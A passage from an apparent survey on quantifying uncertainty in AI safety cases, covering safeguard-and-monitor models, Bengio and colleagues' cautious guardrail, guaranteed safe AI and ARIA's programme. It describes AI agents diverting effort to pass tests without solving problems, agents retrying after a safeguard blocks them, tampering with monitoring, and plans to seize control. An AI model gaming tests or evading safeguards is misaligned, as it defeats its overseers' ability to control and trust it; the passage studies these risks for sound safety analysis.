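In the model, a developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard from every later AI system. Nobody has measured the productivity of this research, which is how much protection a month of it provides.

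Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on the monthly hazard and a limit on how late each stage of development arrives. Without protection, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the hazard limit, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgements, each halving takes just under three months if all computing power goes to safety research, so the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. With the 12-month delay the regulator allows, 30 months are available.

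With *a* for true productivity divided by the fitted value, the promises can both hold only if

$$\frac{2.95}{a}\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{unprotected hazard}}{\text{hazard limit}}\right) \le 18 + \text{permitted delay in months}$$

With Gan's numbers, *a* must be at least 0.57. The table shows the result of changing one other input at a time.

| Input changed | Shortest time at fitted productivity | Smallest workable value of *a* |
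|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 months | 0.57 |
| Catastrophe probability at full speed is 50% | 14.3 months | 0.48 |
| Catastrophe probability at full speed is 90% | 19.4 months | 0.65 |
| Hazard limit is ten times as strict | 27.0 months | 0.90 |
| Permitted delay is 6 months | 17.2 months | 0.72 |

People who disagree about whether catastrophe is 50% or 90% likely would therefore need similar values of *a*. Doubling the hazard adds only one halving, because the hazard enters through a logarithm. Productivity has a proportional effect. If it is half the fitted value, the safety research takes 34.4 months and the regulator cannot keep both promises.

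This condition is only a minimum, since a developer that devotes all its computing power to safety never finishes the final system. Gan therefore studies a policy in which the developer first does only safety research while its computing power keeps growing. It can then follow the full-speed development path with a smaller share of that power. After a year's delay, for instance, it needs one eighth of its computing power where it would originally have needed half.

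This policy requires productivity to be within 21% of the minimum, which means at most about 0.69 of the fitted value. In a version that puts all the spare computing power into safety research, the probability of catastrophe at that productivity is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator knew that productivity equalled the fitted value, the policy of this type with the smallest loss to customers would take 7.5 months of initial research, and customers would lose 4.1%. Much of the 13% loss therefore comes from having to plan for low productivity.

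The ranking of policies also depends on how productive safety research is. In this model, some of the risk comes from having a powerful system in use, and the rest comes from each advance to a stronger one. Slower development prolongs the first risk and does not by itself reduce the second, so delay helps when safety research lowers the risk by more than the extra months add.

A rule that fixes how computing power is divided makes the dates of development predictable, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research is. A limit on the hazard makes the risk predictable but not the dates, because development slows if safety research turns out to be weak. The better rule depends on whether the regulator worries more about catastrophe or about being overtaken by a rival, and a more precise estimate of the 75% would not settle that.

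The estimate is most sensitive to expert judgement, but it also depends on the form of the model. Learning first works well because knowledge gained from early systems still protects against later ones. If early methods lost half their value on stronger systems, the initial research would protect about as well as if it had been half as productive, and that level of productivity is below the minimum. Gan finds that the gap between the minimum and what the policy needs widens when early research is less productive or its results lose value.

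### When a small change moves the model to another outcome

In the cyber and pacing models, a small change in an input causes a fairly small change in the result. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents an economic model in which a small change can make the result jump. In this model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which can use it for productive work or divert it to something the owner does not value, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely.

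When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, which discourages further diversion because the agents also care about profit. A higher risk of a common loss has the opposite effect, because it reduces the profit an agent can expect but doesn't change its reward from diversion.

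An agent diverts capacity until a little more would gain as much in test scores as it would lose in expected profit. In Pinter's notation, this condition is

$$m \times \text{profit per unit of capacity} = \frac{\psi}{b_0 + b}$$

where *m* is the share of profit that survives the common loss on average, *b* is the capacity diverted, *ψ* is the weight the agent gives to the test score, and *b*₀ controls how quickly the reward for diversion levels off.

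An invented example shows how the jump happens. Each firm has one unit of capacity, profit per unit is 1, *b*₀ is 0.1, and the effect on wages is ignored. A shared loss destroys 80% of income, with a probability of 1% if agents divert less than half of all capacity and 75% otherwise. The average share of profit that survives is therefore 0.992 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. An agent diverts *ψ*/*m* − 0.1, up to all of its capacity.

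| Weight *ψ* | Diverted if agents expect a 1% risk | Diverted if agents expect a 75% risk | Risks that match what agents expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 40% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 65% | 1% or 75% |
| 0.7 | 61% | 100% | 75% |

At a weight of 0.3, the same parameters allow two outcomes. The risk stays low if agents expect it to be low, because they then divert little, but it is high if they expect a high risk and divert more than half. Above a weight of about 0.6, the low-risk outcome is no longer possible.

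A derivative would not reveal this, because at a weight of 0.3 in the low-risk outcome, a small change in *ψ* does not change the probability of loss. To find it, an analyst would have to search the whole plausible range of *ψ* and look for every outcome at each value. Reporting the average probability would also be misleading, because it describes neither outcome.

No data exist on how much weight AI agents give to such rewards across an economy, so Pinter asked several leading language models for plausible parameter values and scenarios. Their central values give a single outcome with relatively little diversion, and the common loss adds little to it. Less favourable scenarios can imply much larger losses. Pinter presents this as exploratory and says that identifying agents' preferences would need careful statistical work.

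Agreement between language models would be weak evidence for the central values, since the models are trained on much of the same text and could share an error. A shared error matters more here than in an estimate that simply multiplies its inputs, because it could put the modeled economy on the wrong side of a jump. The jump comes from the form of the model. Pinter proves that only one outcome exists when the probability of loss is held fixed.

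Pinter's policy conclusions also depend on the model's form. In a one-sector economy, under certain conditions, firms invest too much in AI capacity because each ignores its effect on wages and the common risk. A small coordinated cut in this investment would make people better off. This result does not require a precise estimate of the probability of loss, and it can also hold if firms hire workers before the agents allocate capacity.

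Adding a second sector can reverse the conclusion. In Pinter's example, software and consumer devices are both needed to make a final product. More AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so agents in the software sector return to useful work. Total diversion falls, and people are better off. Whether a small charge on capacity raises or lowers welfare depends on which sector it applies to. The price effect that reduces diversion disappears if the two goods can easily replace each other.

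Spending on checking the agents' work also has mixed effects. If every firm checks more, useful work increases and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and partly restores the incentive to divert. More checking alone therefore need not improve welfare, but moving some spending from AI capacity to checking can. A regulator choosing between these policies would need to know how the sectors interact, which better estimates of *ψ* would not show.

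## When the environment model itself is wrong

Better parameter estimates cannot correct a model that leaves something out. Structural uncertainty is doubt about a model's states, connections and assumptions rather than its numbers. An uncertainty set over parameters contains many possible environments, but they all share the structure the analyst chose.

In the running example, the agent can reach Harm only through Hazard, where the safeguard has a chance to stop it. Suppose the agent can also cause harm during ordinary work, for example by deleting a file that looks unimportant, and the safeguard does not check for this. If it happens with probability *u* at each step, the formula becomes

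$$w = \frac{u + pq}{d + u + pq}$$

Leaving the pathway out is the same as setting *u* to zero. If *u* is actually 0.0002, the probability of harm is 2.1%, which is higher than the 1.2% worst case over the developer's ranges for *p* and *q*, with *d* at 0.01. Staging more hazards would not reveal the error, because the pathway bypasses the safeguard. There is also about a 14% chance that the developer's 10,000 observed steps would contain no such harm.

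A false assumption can do similar damage. In the model, the agent goes back to work after the safeguard blocks it. Suppose the agent instead tries again in another way 20% of the time, and the safeguard misses 10% of these second attempts. About 3% of hazards then lead to harm rather than 1%, and the probability of harm is 0.3%. This is still within the developer's bounds, but only because one miss in 100 tests left a wide range for *q*. With 100 misses in 10,000 staged hazards, the range for *q* would narrow to about 0.8% to 1.2%, and the worst case would fall to 0.24%, which is below the actual 0.3%.

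Physics has well-known cases of estimates that were wrong because the model left something out. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Its true age is about 4.5 billion years, and his estimate was wrong partly because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied most of the energy.

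### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use these cases to argue that a calculated risk is always conditional. It is the probability of harm if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability also depends on what happens if the argument is unsound:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})$$

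Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

An argument is sound in this sense if its theory and model are adequate for the purpose and its calculations are correct. Kelvin's theory was inadequate, and so was the Castle Bravo model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies in which 1% to 2% of drug administrations had the wrong dose. They consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the chance that a risk analyst gets a simple calculation wrong.

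Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that colliders might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. For an earlier American collider, physicists had put the risk from such matter below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times that limit.

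That argument did have a flaw, which went unnoticed for the collider's first five years. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but anyone alive to make the argument must live on a planet that survived. Correcting for this gave an even lower risk, so the flaw was harmless, but it still shows that experts can miss a gap in an argument about the end of the world.

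The LHC's safety analysis was stronger because it had several layers, each guarding against some of the ways the previous one could be wrong. Physicists expected any black hole to evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from such black holes. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

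Ord and colleagues asked what would have to be true for this analysis to be enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the analysis is one in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for assuming so low a number without further argument. Their point was that the safety report had not settled the matter, not that the LHC was dangerous.

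### What two guesses do to the 0.1%

Suppose the developer in the running example thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, and a 10% chance of harm per deployment if it is. The overall probability is

$$0.000999 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.0059$$

or about 0.6%. More than 80% of this comes from the chance that the model is wrong. A safeguard that never failed within the model would lower the total only to 0.5%.

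The harms would cluster, as they would with a flaw in a shared safeguard. The developer should expect about one harm across 1,000 deployments if the environment model is right, and about 100 if it is wrong.

An obvious objection is that the 5% and the 10% are guesses. Other guesses give very different totals:

| Chance that the model is wrong | Total if harm is then 1% likely | Total if 10% likely | Total if 50% likely |
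|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.14% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 0.28% | 2.1% | 10% |

The 0.6% is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, but the formula supports some conclusions that need fewer guesses. If the developer keeps the 5% chance that the model is wrong but has no idea how likely harm would be in that case, the total risk must be between 0.095% and 5.1%. Doubt about the model can lower its original estimate of 0.1% only slightly, but can raise it about fiftyfold. Ord and colleagues give this reply to people who say that uncertainty could just as well reduce a risk. It could if the calculated risk were moderate, but when the calculated risk is very small, almost any alternative is larger.

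The developer can also work backwards from a risk limit to the confidence it requires. With a limit of 0.25%, and a 10% chance of harm if the model is wrong, the developer must be at least 98.5% sure that the model is right. Defending the limit therefore requires defending that level of confidence, however precisely the developer knows *p* and *q*. Reducing the calculated risk from 0.1% to one in a million would lower the total only from 0.6% to 0.5%.

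Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be flawed. They point out that even if there is a 90% chance that it is, readers of the one-in-a-billion report should still estimate the probability at about one in ten million.

Testing a model on events more common than the harm can reduce the chance of a structural error. In the running example, if second attempts follow 20% of blocks, 10 hazards would include at least one second attempt about 89% of the time. A developer who read the records of those hazards would probably find the false assumption before anyone was harmed.

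### Keeping several rival models

A developer who suspects a particular error can add a second model instead of guessing one overall chance of being wrong. A multi-environment MDP is a set of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities, and the goal is to find one policy that works in all of them. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2014) gives the example of a treatment for two groups of patients who respond differently. The doctor cannot tell at the start which group a patient belongs to, so the treatment has to work for both.

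The models can differ in structure. If one expert thinks a state is missing, the analyst adds it to every model and sets its probability to zero in the models of experts who disagree. In the running example, one model could assume that a blocked agent goes back to work, and the other that it makes a second attempt 20% of the time. When a hazard or a second attempt arises, the system can rely on the safeguard or ask the human reviewer, who misses 2% of each. In this example, the agent never makes a second attempt after the reviewer has refused.

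| Policy | Harm if there are no second attempts | Harm if there are second attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always rely on the safeguard | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Always ask the reviewer | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Safeguard first, reviewer for second attempts | 0.10% | 0.14% |

The last policy has the lowest worst case of the three, and it has no downside if second attempts never happen. The developer can choose it without deciding which expert is right or how likely each is to be right.

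Intervals wide enough to cover both models would also cover many environments that neither expert believes in. A finite set of environments avoids this, and it lets the agent learn which environment it is in, since the true one stays the same throughout a run. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) points out that an agent never has to reconsider an environment it has ruled out. However, even the smallest policy that is certain to reach its target in every environment may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of environments.

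The problem is still easier than planning with hidden information in general. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the current state directly, and no algorithm can solve many of the standard verification questions. Here the only hidden fact is which environment is the true one, and Raskin shows that several of those questions become solvable, some efficiently. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) combines hidden states with an unknown environment. In this setting, experts may disagree about transitions, what the agent can observe, and what counts as success. The paper's method computes policies with the best worst-case reward on versions of standard test problems.

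These methods cover only the models on the list. Neither model in the table includes the harm that bypasses the safeguard, so if that pathway exists, all six figures are too low.

### Searching for a cautious but plausible theory

A worst case over rival models gives a far-fetched model as much influence as a well-supported one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose looking for the most pessimistic theory only among those that the data leave reasonably plausible. They imagine a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that expert is in the minority. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate is always safe but may forbid nearly everything.

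Suppose a developer has three theories of the running example, and has used Bayes' rule to update their probabilities on the data:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 0.1% |
| Second attempts | 9% | 0.3% |
| Harm that bypasses the safeguard | 1% | 2.1% |

The average, weighted by plausibility, is 0.14%. This is the developer's best estimate but not an upper bound, because the true figure may be 2.1%.

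The simplest method multiplies each theory's plausibility by its probability of harm, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. Bengio and colleagues prove that this bound is eventually correct if the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, but they do not say how much data is enough. For the theories in the table, the method picks the original model, so the bound would be 0.1%, which is wrong if either of the other theories is true.

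Their main result also covers data that are not independent, such as the record of an agent that learns as it acts. It works as follows:

1. Rank the theories from most to least plausible, given the data.
2. Choose a small number α. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Use the highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

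The bound holds throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. With α at 0.05, the developer would keep the top two theories and get a bound of 0.3%. But if the true theory's prior could be as low as 10% and the developer wants 90% confidence, α must be below 0.01. The developer would then also keep the third theory, and the bound would rise to 2.1%.

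A second, weaker bound is easier to compute because it needs no ranking. It equals the highest product of plausibility and harm, divided by δ times the true theory's starting probability. In the example, this gives 9%. If the true theory's starting probability were one in a thousand, the bound would be 900%, which is too high to rule anything out.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown rewards, and the game "explodes" if a reward is too high. A guardrail blocks any option whose bounded risk is above a threshold. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked little, and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plausibility-weighted average. Because there were 1,024 equally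 likely theories, a guarantee with 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, in the range where the guardrail is most restrictive.

In the game, the true theory was also on the list with a starting probability above zero, which is the assumption that matters most for structural uncertainty. If no theory includes the missing pathway, the data may favour whichever theory best predicts ordinary events, even if it is badly wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues hope later work can use partial theories instead of needing one complete, correct theory. They also leave open how to compute the probabilities for realistic sets of theories, and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate.

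Some errors can't be detected from the data. One theory might define harm by what really happens, and another by what the monitoring system records. The two make the same predictions until the monitoring fails. With a small enough α, the cautious set will probably contain both. An AI system could then avoid tampering with the monitoring, if tampering counts as harmful under the first theory.

### Guaranteed safe AI

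*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and err on the side of including too much.

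They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people cannot inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, which people test against known scientific models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they faithfully simplify the laws of physics |
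| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Only level 5 removes structural uncertainty about the world, and few useful requirements can be met at that level. For example, a program can sort a list correctly in every possible world, but whether a program's advice injures someone depends on the world. Level 4 would require enormous computation. For systems that deal with people or the economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to produce much of the model.

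They do not require a probability for everything. For each state and action, the world model may give a set of probability distributions, as a robust MDP does. It can also list the things a person might do without saying how likely each is, and the verifier must then check them all. This avoids the need for an accurate model of human behaviour, which they doubt anyone could build in a form that people can understand. The resulting guarantee is looser, since the list has to include careless and malicious behaviour.

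They also suggest a simple correction for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps. Over 100 steps, an ε of one in 2,000 lowers a 100% guarantee to about 95%. This correction counts every model error as a failure, so nobody has to estimate how often errors cause harm, but somebody still has to justify ε. They recommend monitoring the system for observations that contradict the model, with a trusted backup ready to take over.

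### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the original plan. Current tests check an AI system on a finite list of questions, which shows little about other situations. The programme aimed instead for a probabilistic guarantee over an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only if a proof showed that the risk was below a limit. The modelling language would handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where there are no agreed probabilities.

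Dalrymple wanted early applications of the plan to be in areas that scientists already understand in principle, where good measurements are possible and small differences in starting conditions do not make predictions unreliable. Examples included electricity grids and supply chains. These criteria exclude many of the settings where structural errors are most likely.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that a dedicated machine-learning team no longer seemed worthwhile. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026 by Nora Ammann, his successor as director, moved that team's £18 million into modelling and proof tools and made cybersecurity the first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million and dropped a planned funding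 round for software-controlled physical systems, although existing projects continue. One of these has built mathematical models of drug supply chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists rolling funding for cybersecurity as open.

ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not a failure of world modelling. But software is an easier test of the original idea, because its possible behaviours mostly follow from code that people can read. Even there, models have left out pathways. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

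For scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. Consistency is a much weaker property. Kelvin's calculation was consistent with the physics of the time, but its result was wrong.

### Can a world model be good enough?

Critics doubt that anyone can model the open world well enough for strong guarantees. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that guaranteed safe AI aims for formal proofs of safety, which go far beyond the tolerance estimates that engineers make with models of forces in buildings and bridges. A bridge also has far fewer relevant pathways to harm than an AI assistant, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers. Widespread use of AI also changes the world that the model describes, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves advise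 developers to assume that such changes will happen.

Proponents argue that an incomplete model can still be useful, and they cite bridges as an example. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory helped to bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers also learned from the collapses, and nobody wants to learn about catastrophic AI risks by waiting for catastrophes to happen.

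Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a doubtful model yields a weaker guarantee. This works only for doubts the modellers have thought of, so it would not have helped Kelvin.

They also argue that an AI system would need reliable plans to take control from humans, and that a world predictable enough for such plans is predictable enough to model. The argument has some force for deliberate takeover, but less for accidents, which need no plan. A verifier also has to cover every plan that might work, even though an attacker needs only one.

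Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it does not show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to rely on.

Much of the recent progress has been in proof rather than modelling. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a proponent reported forecasts that AI would prove theorems at a human PhD level by 2026. Better theorem proving makes the verifier more practical, but a proof about the four-state chain would be valid whether or not the agent can bypass the safeguard.

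A developer can try to avoid the problem by adding a catch-all transition from Working to Harm, which stands for every pathway that nobody has thought of. The main evidence about its probability is that none of the 10,000 observed steps ended in harm. At 95% confidence, this allows a total rate of harm of up to 0.0003 per step, or up to 2.9% per deployment. That is almost the same as the 3% bound from counting 100 harmless deployments without any model, so with the catch-all included, the detailed model no longer tightens the bound.

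To justify a lower figure, the developer needs a reason to believe that the unknown pathways are rare or impossible. One way to get such a reason is to restrict what the agent can do. An agent without permission to delete files cannot cause harm by deleting the wrong one, as long as the permission system works. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with similarly narrow tasks, such as proving that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

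## How a safety case should report the uncertainty

The developer in the running example now has a best estimate, a range for each parameter, and several doubts about the model that the ranges don't cover. An executive or regulator then has to approve or refuse the deployment, and what they can decide depends on how the developer reports the uncertainty.

### Inside the claim or outside it

A safety case can include a probability in its main claim, as in "the probability of harm in one deployment is below 1%". It can also use a probability to express confidence in the argument for that claim, as in "we are 95% confident that this deployment is acceptably safe". Barrett and colleagues also mention an indirect approach, in which a developer follows a standard that links the amount of safety work to the level of risk. ISO 26262 does this for electronics in cars and DO-178C for aircraft software.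 No such standard exists for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so developers have to judge how much work is enough.

A decision-maker needs to know both the claimed limit on the probability of harm and the developer's confidence in that limit. If a developer is 95% confident that the probability of harm is at most 1%, the chance of no harm could be as low as 94% (0.95 × 0.99), because harm could be certain if the claim is false. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises this minimum only to 94.9%, while keeping the limit at 1% and raising the confidence to 99% raises it to 98%.

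Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate the outside number with Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first checks the argument's logic, then searches for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of it. The developer assigns a probability to each part only after the argument has survived this search.

The example is a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. The claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the AI system offline within 7 days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within 1 day, staff to revise the safety case within 5 days, and the system to go offline within 1 more day. Each of these steps depends on evidence and on an assumption that links the evidence to the claim, such as that a test of the shutdown procedure resembled a real emergency. That gives six components, and the seventh is the assumption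 that the steps follow one another without delay.

There are two ways to combine the seven probabilities:

- The product method multiplies them, which is correct if the components are independent.
- The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each component is false and subtracts the total from 1.

For the overall probability to reach 95%, each component needs a probability of about 99.3% under either method. With lower illustrative values, including 60% for the evidence about monitoring, the product method gives 20%. The other method, which subtracts the total doubt from 100%, gives zero because the doubts add up to more than 100%.

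Summing the doubts does not require independence, although Barrett and colleagues list it as an assumption of both methods. The chance that at least one component is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the components are related. If the separate probabilities are right, one minus that sum is therefore a valid lower limit on the chance that every component is true.

Their other caveats are more serious. Both methods treat every component as necessary, so a thorough argument with many small steps scores lower than a careless one with few. Neither gives credit for a second line of argument. If two independent arguments for the same claim each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is, but adding the second to the list of components would lower the score. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values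 and recommend the method for comparing arguments. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of calculating confidence in this way, and one had a positive view.

If a developer wants to argue for a particular probability, Bloomfield and Rushby advise stating it in the claim and building the case to justify it. This approach suits the running example because the counts of hazards and misses directly support a limit on the probability of harm. Other doubts, such as whether staged hazards resemble real ones, stay outside the claim.

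### Evidence from a system's whole life

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI usually start too late. A typical one describes tests of a finished model and concludes that the model is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. Engineers in industries like aviation keep a safety case up to date from early design until the system is retired. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without real scrutiny.

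They also criticise the template behind the cyber example because it gives evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

The comparison with engines is limited because engineers understand which design choices stop an engine from failing, but nobody knows which training choices reliably stop a language model from deceiving people. A record of careful development may therefore justify less confidence in an AI system than in an engine. The advice to start early still applies to the environment model. In the running example, a developer who had the formula before building the safeguard could have calculated the miss rate the safeguard needed. A developer who keeps counting hazards after release will notice if the estimate goes out of date.

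A safety case can group its uncertainties into the three kinds used by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which are uncertainty about parameters, modelling choices and omissions. In the running example, the safeguard's miss rate is a parameter, whether a blocked agent tries again is a modelling choice, and harm that bypasses the safeguard is an omission. A confidence interval covers only uncertainty about parameters, so the safety case has to address the other two kinds separately.

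### Five forms of report

Suppose the deployment is acceptable if the probability of harm is within a limit of 1%. The table compares five ways to report the uncertainty. For the quantile in the third row, suppose also that the developer has sampled 459 customers and found a risk below the limit for every one.

| Form | In the running example | What a decision-maker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
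| Point estimate | 0.1% | Rank options and predict total harm over many deployments |
| Interval | 0.0008% to 1.2% | Approve if it is all below the limit, refuse if it is all above, otherwise ask for evidence |
| Quantile with confidence | At 99% confidence, at least 99% of customers have a risk below 1% | Limit how many customers face a high risk |
| Map of safe values | The limit holds if *pq* is at most *d*/99 | Check new measurements without repeating the analysis |
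| Assumptions with breaking points | The claim fails if deployments average over 1,000 steps | Decide what to monitor and when to withdraw approval |

An interval, unlike a point estimate, reflects how much evidence supports it, but it does not show which input would have to be wrong for the claim to fail.

People other than the developer can also use the map. With *d* at 0.01, *pq* has to be at most about 0.0001, so a customer whose work produces hazards at three times the estimated rate can see that the safeguard must miss no more than 3.4% of them. Barrett and colleagues recommend pictures over text for executives, and the map can be drawn with *p* on one axis and *q* on the other. A curve separates safe values from unsafe ones, and the developer's ranges form a rectangle. One corner of the rectangle currently crosses the curve, so the claim is unproven, but it fails only if *p* and *q*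 are both near the top of their ranges.

Breaking points are the only form in the table that also covers doubts about the model's structure, because the developer can calculate the value at which an omitted pathway would matter even if they don't know how likely that pathway is.

### When decision rules disagree

Two people with a full account of the uncertainty can still reach different decisions because they follow different decision rules. Suppose the developer can keep the current safeguard, buy a new one, or send every hazard to the human reviewer. The miss rates in this example are invented, and *p* and *d* are set to their estimates.

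| Option | Miss rate | Average probability of harm | 95th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current safeguard | 1%, with a 4% chance that it is really 50% | 0.29% | 0.10% | 4.8% |
| New safeguard | 1.5%, with a 10% chance that it is really 5% | 0.18% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Human reviewer | 2% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

The new safeguard is the best choice under an expected-value rule because it has the lowest average. The current safeguard is best under a rule based on the 95th percentile, and the reviewer is best under a worst-case rule.

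The expected-value rule makes sense when a developer runs many deployments, can tolerate occasional harm, and has good reason to trust the probabilities of 4% and 10%. The worst-case rule suits cases where nobody can defend such probabilities, since it doesn't need them, or where a single harm would be irreversible. However, it can let a far-fetched possibility decide the outcome. The percentile rule is the least suitable here because it ignores the 4% chance of a serious flaw, which is smaller than the 5% that the rule leaves out.

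A safety case should name the rule before the results are known. Otherwise, a developer who prefers the current safeguard can choose the rule that favours it.

### The running example against a 1% limit

The developer's point estimate of 0.1% is well below the 1% limit, but the upper bound of 1.2%, which the developer can state with at least 95% confidence, is above it.

The bound of 1.2% fails narrowly, and only because the developer rounded the ranges outward, from 0.0018 to 0.002 for *p* and from 5.4% to 6% for *q*. Without the rounding, the bound is just under 1% and passes. A result that depends on rounding is a reason to collect more evidence, and the sensitivity analysis showed that evidence from staged hazards is the most useful.

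Suppose the developer stages another 100 hazards and the safeguard misses one, which makes 2 misses in 200. The estimate of *q* is still 1%, so the point estimate does not change. But the upper end of the range for *q* falls to 3.6%, which lowers the bound on the probability of harm to about 0.7%. That bound passes with or without rounding.

The developer ran the second batch because the first had failed, which makes a lucky pass more likely. If the developer planned from the start to run at most two batches, a simple correction is to split the allowed error for *q* between the two batches. The upper end for *q* then rises from 3.6% to 4.0%, and the bound on the probability of harm rises to 0.8%.

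The next table gives the breaking points for a 1% limit. In the third column, the other inputs are at their estimates. In the last column, *p* is 0.002 and *q* is 4%, except where the row varies that input.

| Assumption | Estimate | Breaking point, others at estimates | Breaking point, others at upper ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per step | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| Miss rate on real hazards | 1% | 10% | 5% |
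| Average length of a deployment | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 126 steps |
| Blocked attempts followed by a successful one | None | 9% | 1.1% |
| Steps that cause harm without a hazard | None | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 48,000 |

The last row is the weak point of the case. The developer has only 10,000 steps without harm, but would need more than 140,000 to show by observation alone that the rate is below 1 in 48,000. The claim therefore has to rely on a permission system that prevents the agent from doing anything harmful without triggering the safeguard.

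The developer could then report the result like this:

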